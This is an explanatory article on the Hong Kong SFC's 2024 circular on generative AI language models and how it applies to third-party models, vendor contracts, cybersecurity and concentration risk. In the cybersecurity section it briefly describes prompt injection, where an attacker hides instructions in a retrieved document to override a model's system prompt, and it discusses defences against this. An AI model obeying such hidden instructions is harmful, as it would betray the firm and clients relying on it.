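# Third-party AI models under the Hong Kong SFC's generative AI circular

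## What the circular is and which outside models it covers

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) regulates Hong Kong's securities and futures markets. According to the SFC's *Licensing handbook*, anyone who carries on a regulated activity in those markets needs a licence or registration unless an exemption applies. Regulated activities include dealing in securities, advising on them and managing assets. A company that holds an SFC licence is called a licensed corporation, and licensed corporations include asset managers, hedge funds and private equity firms.

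On 12 November 2024 the SFC sent licensed corporations a circular on generative AI language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. ComplianceDirect, a compliance firm, reprinted the body of the circular in its newsletter. The SFC had first asked a range of local and international firms how they used the technology. Some ran chatbots for clients. Others used language models to summarise information, write research reports, look for investment signals or generate computer code. The SFC supports these uses in principle. But because the models take instructions in everyday language, it worried that a firm with no AI specialists could start using one before it had any controls in place, and that staff might trust a fluent answer without checking it.

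The circular took effect immediately, but the SFC accepted that some firms would need time to update their policies and promised a "pragmatic approach" in judging compliance. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024) treats this as a short-term allowance, which seems right because the SFC tied it to updating policies. A firm that still has not updated its policies in December 2026 can expect little leniency. AI use has meanwhile spread. The SFC surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026, and 95% of the institutions expected to speed up their use of AI over the next year, as the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reported in *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026).

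### Legal standing

The circular explains how firms' existing duties apply to generative AI. The government's Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB) had announced it two weeks earlier in its *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market* (2024), which said the SFC would remind firms of the rules they were already under.

Those rules are mostly in the SFC's *Code of Conduct* (2024) and its *Management, Supervision and Internal Control Guidelines* (2003), and the circular borrows from both. Its first principle opens with almost the same words as the Code's General Principle 3, on having the resources and procedures that the business needs. Its fourth requires "due skill, care and diligence", a phrase from General Principle 2. The circular also tells firms to keep the people who develop a model apart from the people who check it, which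 applies a rule in the 2003 guidelines about separating review from day-to-day operations. The link to the Code is clearer in a second SFC circular, dated 25 November 2024, on firms that supply environmental and social ratings to asset managers. In it, the SFC cites General Principles 2 and 3 as the source of the duty to take care over outside service providers. Checking a model vendor falls under that existing duty, though a model vendor is unusually hard to inspect.

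The Code and the guidelines do not have the force of law, and breaching them does not by itself expose a firm to court proceedings. But in a case under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the main statute, the court must take any relevant provision of them into account. The SFC must also consider whether a breach counts against the firm's fitness to hold a licence. This helps reconcile Freshfields' description of the circular as mandatory with Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), which describes its purpose as guidance on complying with regulatory obligations. A firm that ignores the circular does not break a statute just by doing so, but it would struggle to persuade the SFC that a standard of diligence other than the one the circular sets out for language models was good enough.

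The circular is still in use. When the SFC wrote to firms in June 2026 about AI-enabled cyberattacks, it told those running language models to take the 2024 principles into account, according to Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats*.

### The four core principles

The SFC set out its expectations under four core principles:

1. Senior management must see to it that the firm has effective policies and competent oversight throughout a model's life, from design to retirement.
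2. The firm must manage model risk, which means validating a model before approving it, testing how it performs and monitoring it in use.
3. The firm must guard against cyberattacks on its models and protect the data that goes into them.
4. The firm must choose third-party providers with care and keep them under review.

All four core principles include duties that apply to outside models, though only the fourth explicitly mentions outside suppliers.

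Under the first principle, senior managers must understand the model's risks and limits and be satisfied that it suits the particular use. This is harder when another company built the model. A firm may hand some tasks, such as validation, to a company in its own group, but it remains responsible for them.

Some vendors market products as a cure for hallucination, in which a language model gives plausible but wrong answers. In the second principle, the SFC tells firms to assess such products thoroughly because they have limitations.

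Under the third, the SFC singles out browser extensions built on language models, which staff can often install themselves and which may leak data. It also expects firms to ensure the quality of the data used to train a model. Taken literally, this is difficult for a firm that has bought a commercial model and will probably never see the training data. Elsewhere, the SFC acknowledges that a firm may have little information about a provider's model, and asks such a firm to look harder at how the model performs in the firm's own use.

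### Scope, and two cases at the edge

The circular applies to a licensed corporation that offers services or functionality provided by a language model, or by a third-party product built on one, in relation to its regulated activities. It applies whether the firm built the model, got it from a group company, bought it from an outside provider or downloaded an open-source model, which often has no supplier. A Hong Kong subsidiary is therefore still covered if its head office chose the tool.

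The circular's wording limits its requirements to language models used in connection with regulated activities. An older statistical model that scores trades for fraud is therefore outside them, though the Code and the guidelines still apply to it. The circular covers dealing, asset management and the other regulated activities as well as advice to clients, where the strictest safeguards apply. Freshfields describes it more narrowly, as being about AI in investment advisory services.

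The circular clearly covers a chatbot that a broker buys from a software company and puts on its client website, if the chatbot answers questions about orders, accounts or investment products. The broker is offering clients a function that a language model provides and that relates to its licensed business. This is true even if the vendor wrote all the software and the broker does not know which model it uses.

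A general office assistant is less clear, but the circular seems to cover it when staff use it for regulated work. For example, an asset manager's analysts might use one to summarise research before deciding what to buy. Those summaries feed into managing clients' money, so they seem to be covered even though no client ever sees the assistant. Using it to draft a notice about an office party would not be. The word "offering" might suggest that the SFC had only client services in mind, but the uses it lists at the start include summarising information and finding investment signals, both of which a firm can do entirely in-house. The SFC also has a separate rule for models in a "client interface", which would be pointless if every model in scope were in one. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* paraphrases the scope as covering firms that "use" third-party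 products in relation to regulated activities.

To tell whether the circular applies, a firm therefore has to know what people do with each tool, which its list of software licences doesn't show.

### Model development and model management

A firm's duties for a model in scope depend partly on what the firm has done to it. The SFC divides a model's life into development and management. Development covers design, implementation, customisation, training, testing and calibration. Management covers validation, approval, continuing review and monitoring, use and decommissioning. Firms must properly manage every model in scope, but the development requirements apply only to a firm that itself develops, customises, refines or enhances a model.

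The threshold is low. A firm crosses it by fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen data) or by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up passages in a set of documents and passes them to the model along with the question. Adding a content filter also counts, as does connecting a ready-made model to outside tools, such as software that manages the instructions sent to it.

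| What the firm does with a ready-made model | Development duties | Management duties |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it, links it to documents, adds a content filter or connects external tools | Yes | Yes |
| Only adjusts basic settings, such as the "temperature" that controls how varied the answers are | No | Yes |
| Leaves the model as it is and adds a notice to users | No | Yes |
| Plugs an off-the-shelf product into a system without customising the other parts | No | Yes |

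The main practical consequence for a firm that counts as developing a model is that it should, where practicable, have one group do that work and another validate, approve and monitor the result. For a small broker, this may mean finding a second person who understands the system. The words "where practicable" allow some flexibility, as do the 2003 guidelines, in which the SFC recognises that a small firm may be unable to separate duties.

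The broker that uses its chatbot as delivered has only management duties. If its staff then connect the chatbot to the firm's product documents so that it can answer questions about fees, they have started developing. The asset manager likewise has only management duties for its office assistant until it links the assistant to its research archive, when it takes on development duties too. Many firms have probably made similar connections, since 90% of institutions in the 2026 survey had connected AI tools to internal systems. Some of those connections may fall under the exception for off-the-shelf products, but a firm that has not reviewed its own since buying the tool may have taken on duties without noticing.

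The SFC puts "testing" under development and "validation" under management, and separately asks for end-to-end testing, from what the user types to what the system returns. This gives a firm that uses a product unmodified only a weak argument that it is exempt from end-to-end testing. The firm must still validate the product before approving it and decide whether the output suits its own use, and it is hard to see how it could do that without trying the product.

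### High-risk uses and proportionate measures

The second distinction depends on what the model is used for. A firm may apply the whole circular in proportion to the risk of each use, based on how serious its impact could be and how likely it is to go wrong. The same model can therefore need stricter measures in one department than in another.

The SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a language model to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to investors or clients. A faulty answer could put someone into an unsuitable product. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) points out that the list is open-ended. Firms have to identify other high-risk uses themselves by asking what would happen to clients if the output were wrong.

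For high-risk uses the SFC asks for four extra safeguards:

1. The firm validates, reviews and monitors the model so as to raise its factual accuracy to a level that suits the use.
2. A person checks the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user.
3. The firm tests whether answers stay stable when the wording of a question changes but its meaning does not.
4. The firm tells clients, every time they use the model, that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

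The fourth is a stricter form of the general rule that any model in a client interface needs a prominent notice to the same effect. Outside high-risk uses, the firm need not repeat the notice at each interaction. Human checking does not replace testing, which the SFC expects firms to continue after launch. Firms planning a high-risk use must also follow the existing rules on notifying the SFC of significant changes to their business, and the SFC encourages them to discuss their plans with it early.

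The second safeguard, human review, is the most demanding. A broker's chatbot that tells clients where to find the fee schedule needs only the ordinary notice and monitoring. If it tells them which fund to buy, a person has to read each answer before the client does, which defeats much of the purpose of a chatbot. Clifford Chance and A&O Shearman both report that the SFC allows some flexibility on this, depending on the case. A&O Shearman's example of where a blanket rule would be impractical is the surveillance of staff communications, not advice to clients.

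Whether using the office assistant is high-risk depends largely on where its summaries go. An analyst who reads one and then forms a view is not providing research to anyone. If the firm sends the same summary to clients in a note under its own name, the use looks high-risk, and someone needs to have checked the summary against the original.

Human checking is harder to apply to agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps with limited human direction. The SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said on 2 November 2026 that it was not practical for people to review every intermediate step, and promised further principles-based guidance. 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026), a Chinese news report of the speech, adds that Leung still wanted stricter safeguards for advice to clients, portfolio decisions and trading. Her remarks do not exempt advice chatbots from the human check.

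### The banking regulator and the government

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued a separate circular for them on 19 August 2024, titled *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It covers all generative AI, including images, audio and video, but only in customer-facing applications. The SFC's circular is limited to language models but also covers back-office uses.

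The safeguards also differ. The HKMA asks for human control over outputs particularly in the early stage of deployment, whereas the SFC ties its human check to high-risk uses and sets no end date. The HKMA also wants banks, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out of generative AI at that early stage, an option that does not appear in the body of the SFC's circular. However, none of the HKMA's four headings (governance, fairness, transparency and data privacy) is specifically for outside suppliers. So if a bank and its licensed brokerage subsidiary offer customers the same purchased chatbot, the bank has to consider opt-outs and the subsidiary has to work through a set of provider checks. The HKMA has since published a newer paper. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed it, though smaller banks may find its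 model governance difficult.

The government's overarching policy statement of 28 October 2024 is much more general than either regulator's text. In it, the FSTB asks financial institutions to take a risk-based approach to procuring and using AI, with human oversight. It also notes that a small group of technology firms provides most AI services, and that institutions need contingency plans in case one fails.

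## Choosing, contracting with and monitoring a provider

Many financial firms buy the AI they depend on most from third parties. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The SFC's fourth core principle sets out what Hong Kong firms should assess when they buy a language model. It gives much less guidance on what the contract should contain, and lawyers have filled that gap with advice that sometimes goes further than the circular.

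In a hypothetical case, a broker with 15 staff buys an AI research assistant for its analysts from a small software vendor. An analyst types a question about a listed company, the software finds relevant passages in the company's filings, and a language model writes an answer. A much larger AI developer built the model, and the vendor sends it each question under a contract that the broker has never seen. The analysts use the answers when preparing their own notes for clients. Because the broker uses the product as delivered, it has management duties but no development duties.

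### Selecting the provider

To meet the duty of due skill, care and diligence, a firm should assess whether the provider has "the requisite skills, expertise, resources and controls" to deliver the product to standards acceptable to the firm. The firm therefore needs to set its own standards before comparing vendors. For the broker, it might be enough to write a page stating how accurate the answers must be, how long the tool may be unavailable during trading hours and what information must never leave the firm.

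The SFC is less clear about how much diligence is enough. It calls for "appropriate" diligence and gives some examples, but A&O Shearman thinks firms may need further clarification, which seems fair. The SFC was more specific in its circular on environmental and social ratings. Under that circular, asset managers should understand where a rating's underlying information comes from, how recent it is, whether the supplier used estimates and what the method's limitations are. They can also consult a voluntary code of conduct for ratings suppliers. The body of the AI circular mentions no such code for model vendors, though it does refer firms to the privacy commissioner's AI framework, which deals with personal data.

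The SFC has since consulted on a firmer standard for models in general. According to EY's *Navigating the SFC's consultation paper on general principles for model risk management*, a covered firm would have to select a vendor's model through a process as stringent as the one for building its own, and obtain adequate documentation. A small broker may not be covered, but the proposal still gives any buyer some idea of what the SFC regards as careful selection.

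*Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, recommends model diligence questions and contract terms, which the circular does not require. A firm that adopts them has to decide which vendors they apply to. This is difficult when a vendor sells an ordinary service but uses AI internally to provide it. Debevoise suggests that firms could ask every AI vendor about confidentiality and intellectual property, but only some about bias.

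The broker can ask the vendor how many people maintain the product, which other licensed firms use it, which model it runs on, where the analysts' questions are stored, and whether the developer may keep those questions or train on them. The vendor should be able to answer all of this, but it may know little more about the developer's internal controls than the developer has published.

When a Hong Kong subsidiary uses a tool that its head office bought, an outside company supplies the model. The fourth principle may therefore apply, even though the SFC defines a third-party provider as an external service provider and lists group companies separately. It is safer for the subsidiary to obtain head office's diligence file and check that it covers how its Hong Kong staff use the tool.

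### Judging the model

When a provider offers "limited transparency", the SFC splits validation into two assessments. The firm should assess, "to the extent practicable", whether the provider has an effective framework for managing model risk, which would include how it tests new versions and deals with faults. The firm should also assess whether the model's output and performance suit the firm's specific use, since a competent provider can still sell an unsuitable model. The qualifier "to the extent practicable" applies only to the first assessment.

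Without that qualification, many firms could not use commercial models at all, because developers rarely let customers inspect their training data or internal test results, and a small firm cannot make them. A broker that asks sensible questions, reads what the developer publishes and records what it could not find out has probably done what is practicable. The qualification does not extend to checking that the tool suits the broker's own analysts. The less the broker has learned about the developer, the more its approval of the tool depends on its own tests.

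The broker can run those tests without access to the inside of the model. It could collect 150 questions that its analysts have asked, work out the correct answers from the filings, and put the questions through the whole finished product, because the software may retrieve the wrong passage even when the model works well. Some questions should have no answer in the filings, to check whether the tool reports this. Others should contain a mistake, such as a profit figure from the wrong year, since the SFC treats a model's tendency to echo the user's opinions as a form of hallucination. Rewording some questions would also be worthwhile, although the SFC requires this only for high-risk uses. Validation must also cover security and data controls, so the broker should check, for example, that a former employee's login no longer works.

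A tool with a perfect test score may still make errors. If it makes none on *n* independent questions, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. For 150 questions that is 2%, or an average of one wrong answer a day for an analyst who asks 50 questions daily. The broker could accept that rate if analysts check every figure they use, but it would not justify letting them skip the check. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones analysts will ask later.

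The technology site DigiconAsia says that people with no part in designing, implementing or testing the model should validate it, and that a firm may need to bring in outsiders. The SFC's rule on separating these jobs applies only to firms that develop models, so for this broker independent validation is good practice but not a requirement.

Since March 2026, securities firms have also been able to apply to the GenA.I. Sandbox++, a testing scheme (Timothy Loh LLP, *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2026). A firm probably doesn't need the scheme for a ready-made research assistant, but it might suit a broker planning a chatbot that advises clients.

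### Privacy and intellectual property claims

Testing will not show whether the developer trained its model on articles it had no right to use, or whether the developer mishandles personal data. The SFC therefore asks firms to assess whether a provider's breach of privacy or intellectual property law could have a material adverse impact on the firm or its use of the model. A firm should also assess whether the provider has measures to "protect or indemnify" the firm against resulting claims. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from a stated event.

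Suppose the research assistant reproduces several paragraphs from a newspaper, an analyst copies them into a client note, and the publisher sues the broker. An indemnity could cover the broker's legal costs and any damages. But an indemnity against claims would not help if a court ordered the developer to withdraw the model, because the analysts would lose their tool without anyone having sued the broker. The SFC asks firms to consider harm to their use of the model as well as to the firm itself.

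The law firms describe the indemnity point differently. Clifford Chance mentions the duty to assess the impact of a breach but not indemnities. Debevoise says that firms should assess whether their providers have protection or an indemnity in place. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* says that firms should seek an indemnity "where appropriate". Freshfields goes furthest, saying that firms must ensure clear risk allocation and seek indemnities "where possible".

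Debevoise's reading is closest to the circular. The SFC tells a firm to find out whether protection exists, but not to obtain any. Freshfields also broadens the point about allocating responsibilities, because the circular calls for a clear division only for cybersecurity. Still, a firm that finds a serious exposure and no protection can hardly ignore it. It could negotiate, limit what staff do with the tool, choose another provider or record why it accepts the risk. Asking for an indemnity is usually the easiest of these to try, so Freshfields' version is good advice even though it overstates the rule.

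The broker also needs to check who is giving the indemnity. The developer may indemnify its customers, but its customer here is the vendor, so the broker may have no right to enforce that indemnity. The broker could enforce an indemnity from the vendor, but could recover only what a small software company can pay. The broker should look for a cap on the amount and for exclusions, such as claims about text that the broker's own staff typed in. The protection that the SFC describes covers only alleged breaches of privacy and intellectual property law, so it does not extend to a client's losses from a wrong answer.

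### Dividing cybersecurity duties

The SFC expects the division of cybersecurity responsibilities between firm and provider to be "well-defined and clearly understood", but does not say that it must be in the contract. Linklaters advises using the contract to divide responsibilities for both cybersecurity and data protection. This is sensible, because a firm would struggle to show that an unwritten division was well defined.

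The firm has security duties under the third core principle that it needs the provider's help to carry out. It must encrypt non-public data in storage and in transit, but the analysts' questions may be stored on the vendor's or the developer's servers. It must also identify intrusions promptly and suspend the model where appropriate, which is difficult if the vendor waits a month to report one. The broker and the vendor could agree that the vendor encrypts stored questions and reports any intrusion within 24 hours, while the broker manages staff accounts and decides what analysts may type in. They should also agree who can switch the tool off at a weekend.

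The SFC returned to these risks in its June 2026 cybersecurity circular, warning again that using a language model, including one from an outside provider, may amplify a firm's existing vulnerabilities, according to Davis Polk. Charltons says firms should cover those risks in their incident-handling arrangements as well as in their general cybersecurity framework. One risk the SFC names is an attack that overrides the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In the broker's case, an attacker might hide new instructions in a document that the software later retrieves. Only the vendor can change the system prompt, but the analysts are more likely to notice strange answers, so they need to know whom to call at the vendor.

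### Monitoring and model changes

The SFC expects firms to keep monitoring both the provider and the model, and to document the results of their model validation and reviews. This means periodically checking that the provider still has the staff and money to support the product, and checking that the model remains fit for purpose, particularly after market conditions change. An AI research assistant that a broker tested in a calm year may do worse in a crash, when analysts start asking about trading suspensions and margin calls.

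A firm must also revalidate a model after material changes to its "design, assumptions, input, calculations or output". The SFC does not limit this to the firm's own changes, so a provider's material update counts. If the developer replaced the model behind the research assistant without changing anything on the analysts' screens, the broker would have to revalidate the product but might not know it.

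The broker can partly protect itself by keeping its 150 test questions and asking a sample of them every month. It should not give the questions to the vendor, which might adjust the product to do well on them. If the score drops sharply, the broker has reason to investigate, even if the vendor says nothing has changed. If the vendor announces a new underlying model, the broker should run the whole set again.

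The SFC does not define "material". A new underlying model would almost certainly qualify, while a new screen layout would not. An update that gives an application new powers probably should qualify, even if its answers are just as accurate as before. Among the large institutions the SFC surveyed in 2026, 30% already used agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were piloting it, 证券时报 reported. The SFC said then that controls should be proportionate to an application's permissions and potential impact. If an update let the research assistant send emails or place orders, the broker would need to approve it again because it would, in effect, be a different use.

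Staff can also change how they use a tool even when the tool hasn't been updated. Debevoise recommends checking periodically that staff are keeping to the limits the firm set when it approved the tool. The broker might find analysts pasting clients' portfolios into the tool, or forwarding its answers to clients unedited.

### Audit rights, notice and exit terms

The body of the circular does not require a contract to include audit rights, notice of model changes or exit terms. The Appendix probably does not add them, because the SFC describes it as a list of risk factors for firms' reference. South Korea's financial regulator goes a little further in its guidelines for customer-facing AI, which, according to Freshfields, require firms to monitor systems designed by third parties through periodic reports.

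A Hong Kong firm may still want all three, because each would help it carry out a duty that the SFC does impose.

| Contract term | Duty it supports | What the broker might request |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or information rights | Monitoring the provider's resources and controls | A yearly security report and answers to reasonable questions |
| Notice of model changes | Validating again after a material change | 30 days' notice before the underlying model changes |
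| Exit terms | Retiring a model and planning for disruption | Deletion of its data, and a right to leave if a new version fails its tests |

A&O Shearman advises firms to review existing contracts with providers as well as future ones. A firm that bought its tools before November 2024 may have no right to information it now needs.

Linklaters expects the circular to affect vendors that the SFC does not license. Licensed firms are likely to ask them for help with compliance and for "flow down" obligations, which are contract terms that pass some of a firm's own duties on to its supplier. The SFC addressed the circular to licensed firms, so an unlicensed vendor takes on these duties only if it agrees to them, and how much it accepts depends largely on how much it wants the firm's business.

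### Costs and the limits of bargaining

DigiconAsia lists four compliance costs: training and hiring staff, extra measures for high-risk uses, validating models and checking providers. It warns that some firms may need to apply the high-risk measures to all their uses, because it may be unclear which uses are high-risk. Debevoise expects some firms to need significantly larger compliance budgets. According to 证券时报, even the large institutions in the SFC's 2026 survey named uncertain costs and a shortage of skills among their difficulties.

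The burden probably falls hardest on small firms. Writing 150 test questions takes about as long whether a firm has five analysts or 500, so the work is greater relative to a small firm's business. The SFC's risk-based approach helps a small broker whose tool never deals directly with clients, but a small broker that wants a chatbot to recommend funds must meet the same requirements as a large one.

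The broker has some bargaining power with the vendor, which is also small and may want licensed firms as customers. It can reasonably hope for a written division of security duties, a promise not to train on its data, a capped indemnity and the right to leave if the product gets worse. It has almost no bargaining power with the developer, because the two have no contract and the vendor probably accepted the developer's standard terms. The vendor cannot promise the broker 30 days' notice of a model change if the developer gives the vendor only a week, and it cannot grant the broker a right to inspect the developer that it does not have itself.

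Beyond that point, the broker can only change its own behaviour. It could keep client information out of the tool, have analysts check every figure against the filings and run its test questions weekly instead of monthly. If the remaining risk is still too high for the intended work, it should not buy the product.

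## Depending on a provider: supply chain, outages and concentration

A firm that relies on an outside language model faces three risks from its supplier. Supply-chain risk is the risk that a weak component in the product may let an attacker in or let data out. Continuity risk is the risk that the service may stop. Concentration risk is the risk that many firms may lose a service at the same time because they share a supplier. The SFC gives firms specific duties on supply chains and continuity. Concentration is harder to deal with because no single firm can see or fix it.

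The 15-person broker with the AI research assistant faces all three risks. An attacker could break into the vendor's document store. The developer's model could go down on a day when dozens of companies report results, and rival brokers' tools could go down with it because they run on the same model.

### Weak components and software inventories

The supply-chain duty applies where a firm develops and deploys a provider's model using the provider's data or software. The firm should assess supply-chain vulnerabilities and the risk of data leakage at each component of its system, apply stringent cybersecurity controls, and keep an inventory of the provider's software for security monitoring. This account of the duties is based on Debevoise's summary.

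The broker would take a risk by arguing that the duty does not apply because it develops nothing. A weak component exposes the same data in a finished product as in a customised one, and the broker must protect that data anyway under the third core principle.

The firm must identify the components before it can assess each one. An analyst sees the research assistant as one program, but it might have five parts.

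| Part | Who runs it | What could go wrong | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and browser | The broker | An attacker steals a password | Everything that analyst can see |
| Web application | The vendor | An old software library has a known flaw | Questions and answers from all the vendor's customers |
| Document store | A cloud company the vendor hires | The vendor leaves the store open to outsiders | Any internal papers that analysts upload |
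| Language model | The developer | Hidden instructions in a document change the answers | The text sent with each question |
| Error log | Another company the vendor hires | The log keeps copies for too long | Fragments of questions |

The error log is easy to forget because it has no part in answering questions, but it could hold valuable information. If an analyst asks ten questions about one company's debts the week before the broker downgrades its shares, anyone who reads those questions in the log could trade on them, even though they contain no client data.

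The inventory matters most when someone discloses a new flaw. Suppose a researcher announces that a widely used software library lets attackers read files. With an up-to-date inventory, the broker can check that day whether the research assistant contains the library, instead of waiting for the vendor to tell it, and ask when the vendor will fix the flaw.

Only the vendor can list most of the components in the inventory. Such a list, called a software bill of materials, normally gives each component's name, version and supplier. It goes out of date with every release, so the broker should ask for a new one each time. The model would probably appear as a single line, because its developer is unlikely to disclose what is inside it.

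### The June 2026 cybersecurity circular

The SFC extended several of these expectations on 2 June 2026 in a circular about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the circular went to licensed corporations, SFC-licensed virtual asset service providers and their associated entities. The HKMA issued its own circular. In a press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026), the SFC warned that the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, could make attacks more frequent, targeted and sophisticated.

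The fullest account of the measures is Timothy Loh LLP's *Circular to licensed corporations, SFC-licensed virtual asset service providers and associated entities* (2026), a summary that the law firm produced with AI. It reports that cybersecurity incidents in Hong Kong rose about 27%, from 12,536 in 2024 to 15,877 in 2025. This citywide count does not show how many of the attackers used AI. The SFC is concerned that attackers are taking less and less time to exploit a flaw after someone finds or discloses it. A firm that updates its software inventory once a year will therefore often react too late.

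The June circular calls for a broader inventory than the 2024 circular does, covering hardware, software, networks, databases and cloud services. Firms should identify which of these are open to the outside, critical to the business or dependent on third-party components. The broker could sensibly keep one list for both circulars.

Firms also need procedures for AI-enabled attacks on the service providers that support their critical operations. In practice, a firm must decide in advance what to do when it learns that attackers have broken into a vendor. It might cut the connection, change every password and work out which questions the attackers could have read.

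Firms can also limit connectors and tool permissions to what the use requires. They should treat outside emails, documents and web pages as potentially hostile, and have a second person approve high-impact actions. The research assistant needs to read company filings, but it doesn't need access to client accounts or the order system. If the broker blocks that access, an attacker who takes over the vendor's software can do much less damage. Limiting access is probably the most useful measure for a small firm, because it works even if the firm knows little about the vendor's security.

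Firms should regularly test their incident procedures and contingency plans through simulated attacks or tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. The broker might find, for example, that nobody can disconnect the research assistant when one particular employee is on leave.

The SFC expects more of some firms than others. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* lists fund depositaries and virtual asset trading platforms among the firms that must implement every control in the circular's appendix. Gibson Dunn says the circulars are especially relevant to firms and banks engaged in electronic trading, particularly large retail brokers. A small research broker can probably do less, but it still has to review its measures.

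### Outages and contingency plans

A model can also stop working without any attack. A firm should assess how much it depends on a provider to deliver its service consistently, and how a disruption would affect the firm and its clients. It should also have contingency plans, particularly for critical operations, in case the use of any model is "disrupted or suspended". The firm may have to suspend a model itself after an intrusion, so its plan has to work even when the provider's service is running normally.

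A product built from several services is usually less reliable than any one of them. Suppose the vendor's application and the developer's model each work 99.5% of the time, and the cloud company's servers work 99.9% of the time. If the research assistant needs all three and they fail independently, it works 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.999 of the time, or about 98.9%. It would be down for almost eight hours in a 30-day month. A vendor's 99.5% promise might cover only its own application, limiting that application's downtime to 3.6 hours, so the broker should ask which parts the promise covers.

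Debevoise's summary does not define critical operations. One sensible test is how long the firm could manage without the tool before clients were harmed. The research assistant is probably not critical by that test, because if it fails, the analysts go back to reading filings themselves and their notes come out later.

Staff may be unable to cover for a client chatbot during an outage. For example, a retail broker's chatbot might answer 900 questions a day when its staff could answer only 300. An outage would leave 600 questions unanswered on an ordinary day, and 2,400 if the market fell sharply and questions tripled. Some of those clients would be asking whether their orders had gone through. A workable plan might put answers to common questions on a fixed web page, reserve the telephone line for clients with open orders and bring in staff from other departments. The broker should base its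 plan on a day of heavy demand, when a busy provider may also be more likely to fail.

A firm can become more dependent on a provider without deciding to. If the retail broker stops replacing staff who leave its call centre, the 300 might fall to 150 within a year, and a plan that once looked adequate would fail. The broker should therefore repeat the assessment when either its staffing or the software changes.

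Hong Kong firms worry about disruption. In a study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, 54% of financial institutions named operational disruption as a challenge in adopting agentic AI, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* (2026). The only challenge named as often was the difficulty of explaining AI output. The institute's executive director, Enoch Fung, linked the disruption risk mainly to cybersecurity and warned firms against treating risk management as a checklist. The figure reflects the difficulties firms expect, not how often their tools have failed.

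### Whether a firm can switch models

A firm whose contingency plan is to switch to another model has to validate the replacement before using it. If it starts looking for one only after an outage begins, it cannot switch immediately.

For the broker, validation would mean running its 150 test questions on the new product. If an analyst needs four minutes to check each answer, that takes ten hours, not counting any security checks or management approval. An outage that lasts an afternoon would usually be over by then. Switching to a product the firm hasn't already validated is more realistic if the provider goes out of business, stops serving Hong Kong or withdraws the model, because the firm may then have weeks to find a replacement.

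A replacement helps in a short outage only if the firm has already validated it. That means paying for two products, running the monthly sample of questions on both, and repeating the full test whenever either one changes materially. Fine-tuning generally cannot be moved from one developer's model to another's, so a firm that has customised its model also has to fine-tune the standby separately and validate the result.

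A cheaper approach is to approve the standby for fewer uses. The broker might let analysts use a second product to find passages in filings but not to calculate figures, and test it only for finding passages. This seems consistent with the SFC's risk-based approach. According to DigiconAsia, the SFC seems to have stepped back from explicit validation standards after hearing from the industry, which gives firms some room to decide how much testing a limited use needs. Firms have less room in high-risk uses, where the extra safeguards also apply to the standby. The safer fallback there is to have the chatbot stop giving recommendations and a licensed adviser take over.

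Some vendors may switch models themselves. If the research assistant automatically sends questions to a second developer's model whenever the first is down, the analysts may never notice an outage, but they will be using a model the broker has not tested. The broker should ask whether this can happen and, if it can, either test the product with both models or ask the vendor to turn the feature off.

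### Many firms, one model

Concentration risk gets only brief treatment. IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions*, a summary by an investor services company, attributes it to "reliance on a limited number of external service providers" to develop, train and maintain language models. The wording is IQ-EQ's and probably paraphrases the circular's Appendix. The duties Debevoise sets out concern each firm's dependence on its own providers. They do not require a firm to find out which others use the same provider, and they do not limit how many may do so.

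In a hypothetical example, ten brokers buy client chatbots from five vendors, with two brokers per vendor. Vendors A, B, C and D run on the same language model, while vendor E runs on a different one. Each broker has assessed its vendor and written a contingency plan that names one of the other four vendors as a fallback, which the broker has validated in advance.

When the shared model goes down, eight of the ten brokers lose their chatbots. A customer of vendor A who chose a fallback at random, without asking about the underlying model, had a three in four chance of picking B, C or D, which are also down. If all eight chose this way, about six would have no working fallback. Each broker's plan looks sound by itself because the fallback is a different product from a different company.

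The risk to any one broker also looks the same whether or not vendors share a model. Suppose each model fails on 1% of trading days, independently of the others, and nothing else fails.

| | Five separate models | Four vendors share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given broker's chatbot is down on a given day | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of brokers affected per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least eight brokers are down on the same day | About 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100 |

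A broker can work out the first row from its own service record, but the last row requires knowing which model each vendor uses. Even if all the brokers knew this, they could not solve the problem separately. The eight would all name vendor E as their fallback, so on the day of the outage E would have to serve ten brokers instead of two and might well fail under the load.

A shared model can also cause trouble even when it is running normally. If it misreads a new type of bond in the same way for all eight brokers, their clients get the same wrong answer on the same day. Each broker's own testing reduces this risk only if some of them happen to ask about that bond.

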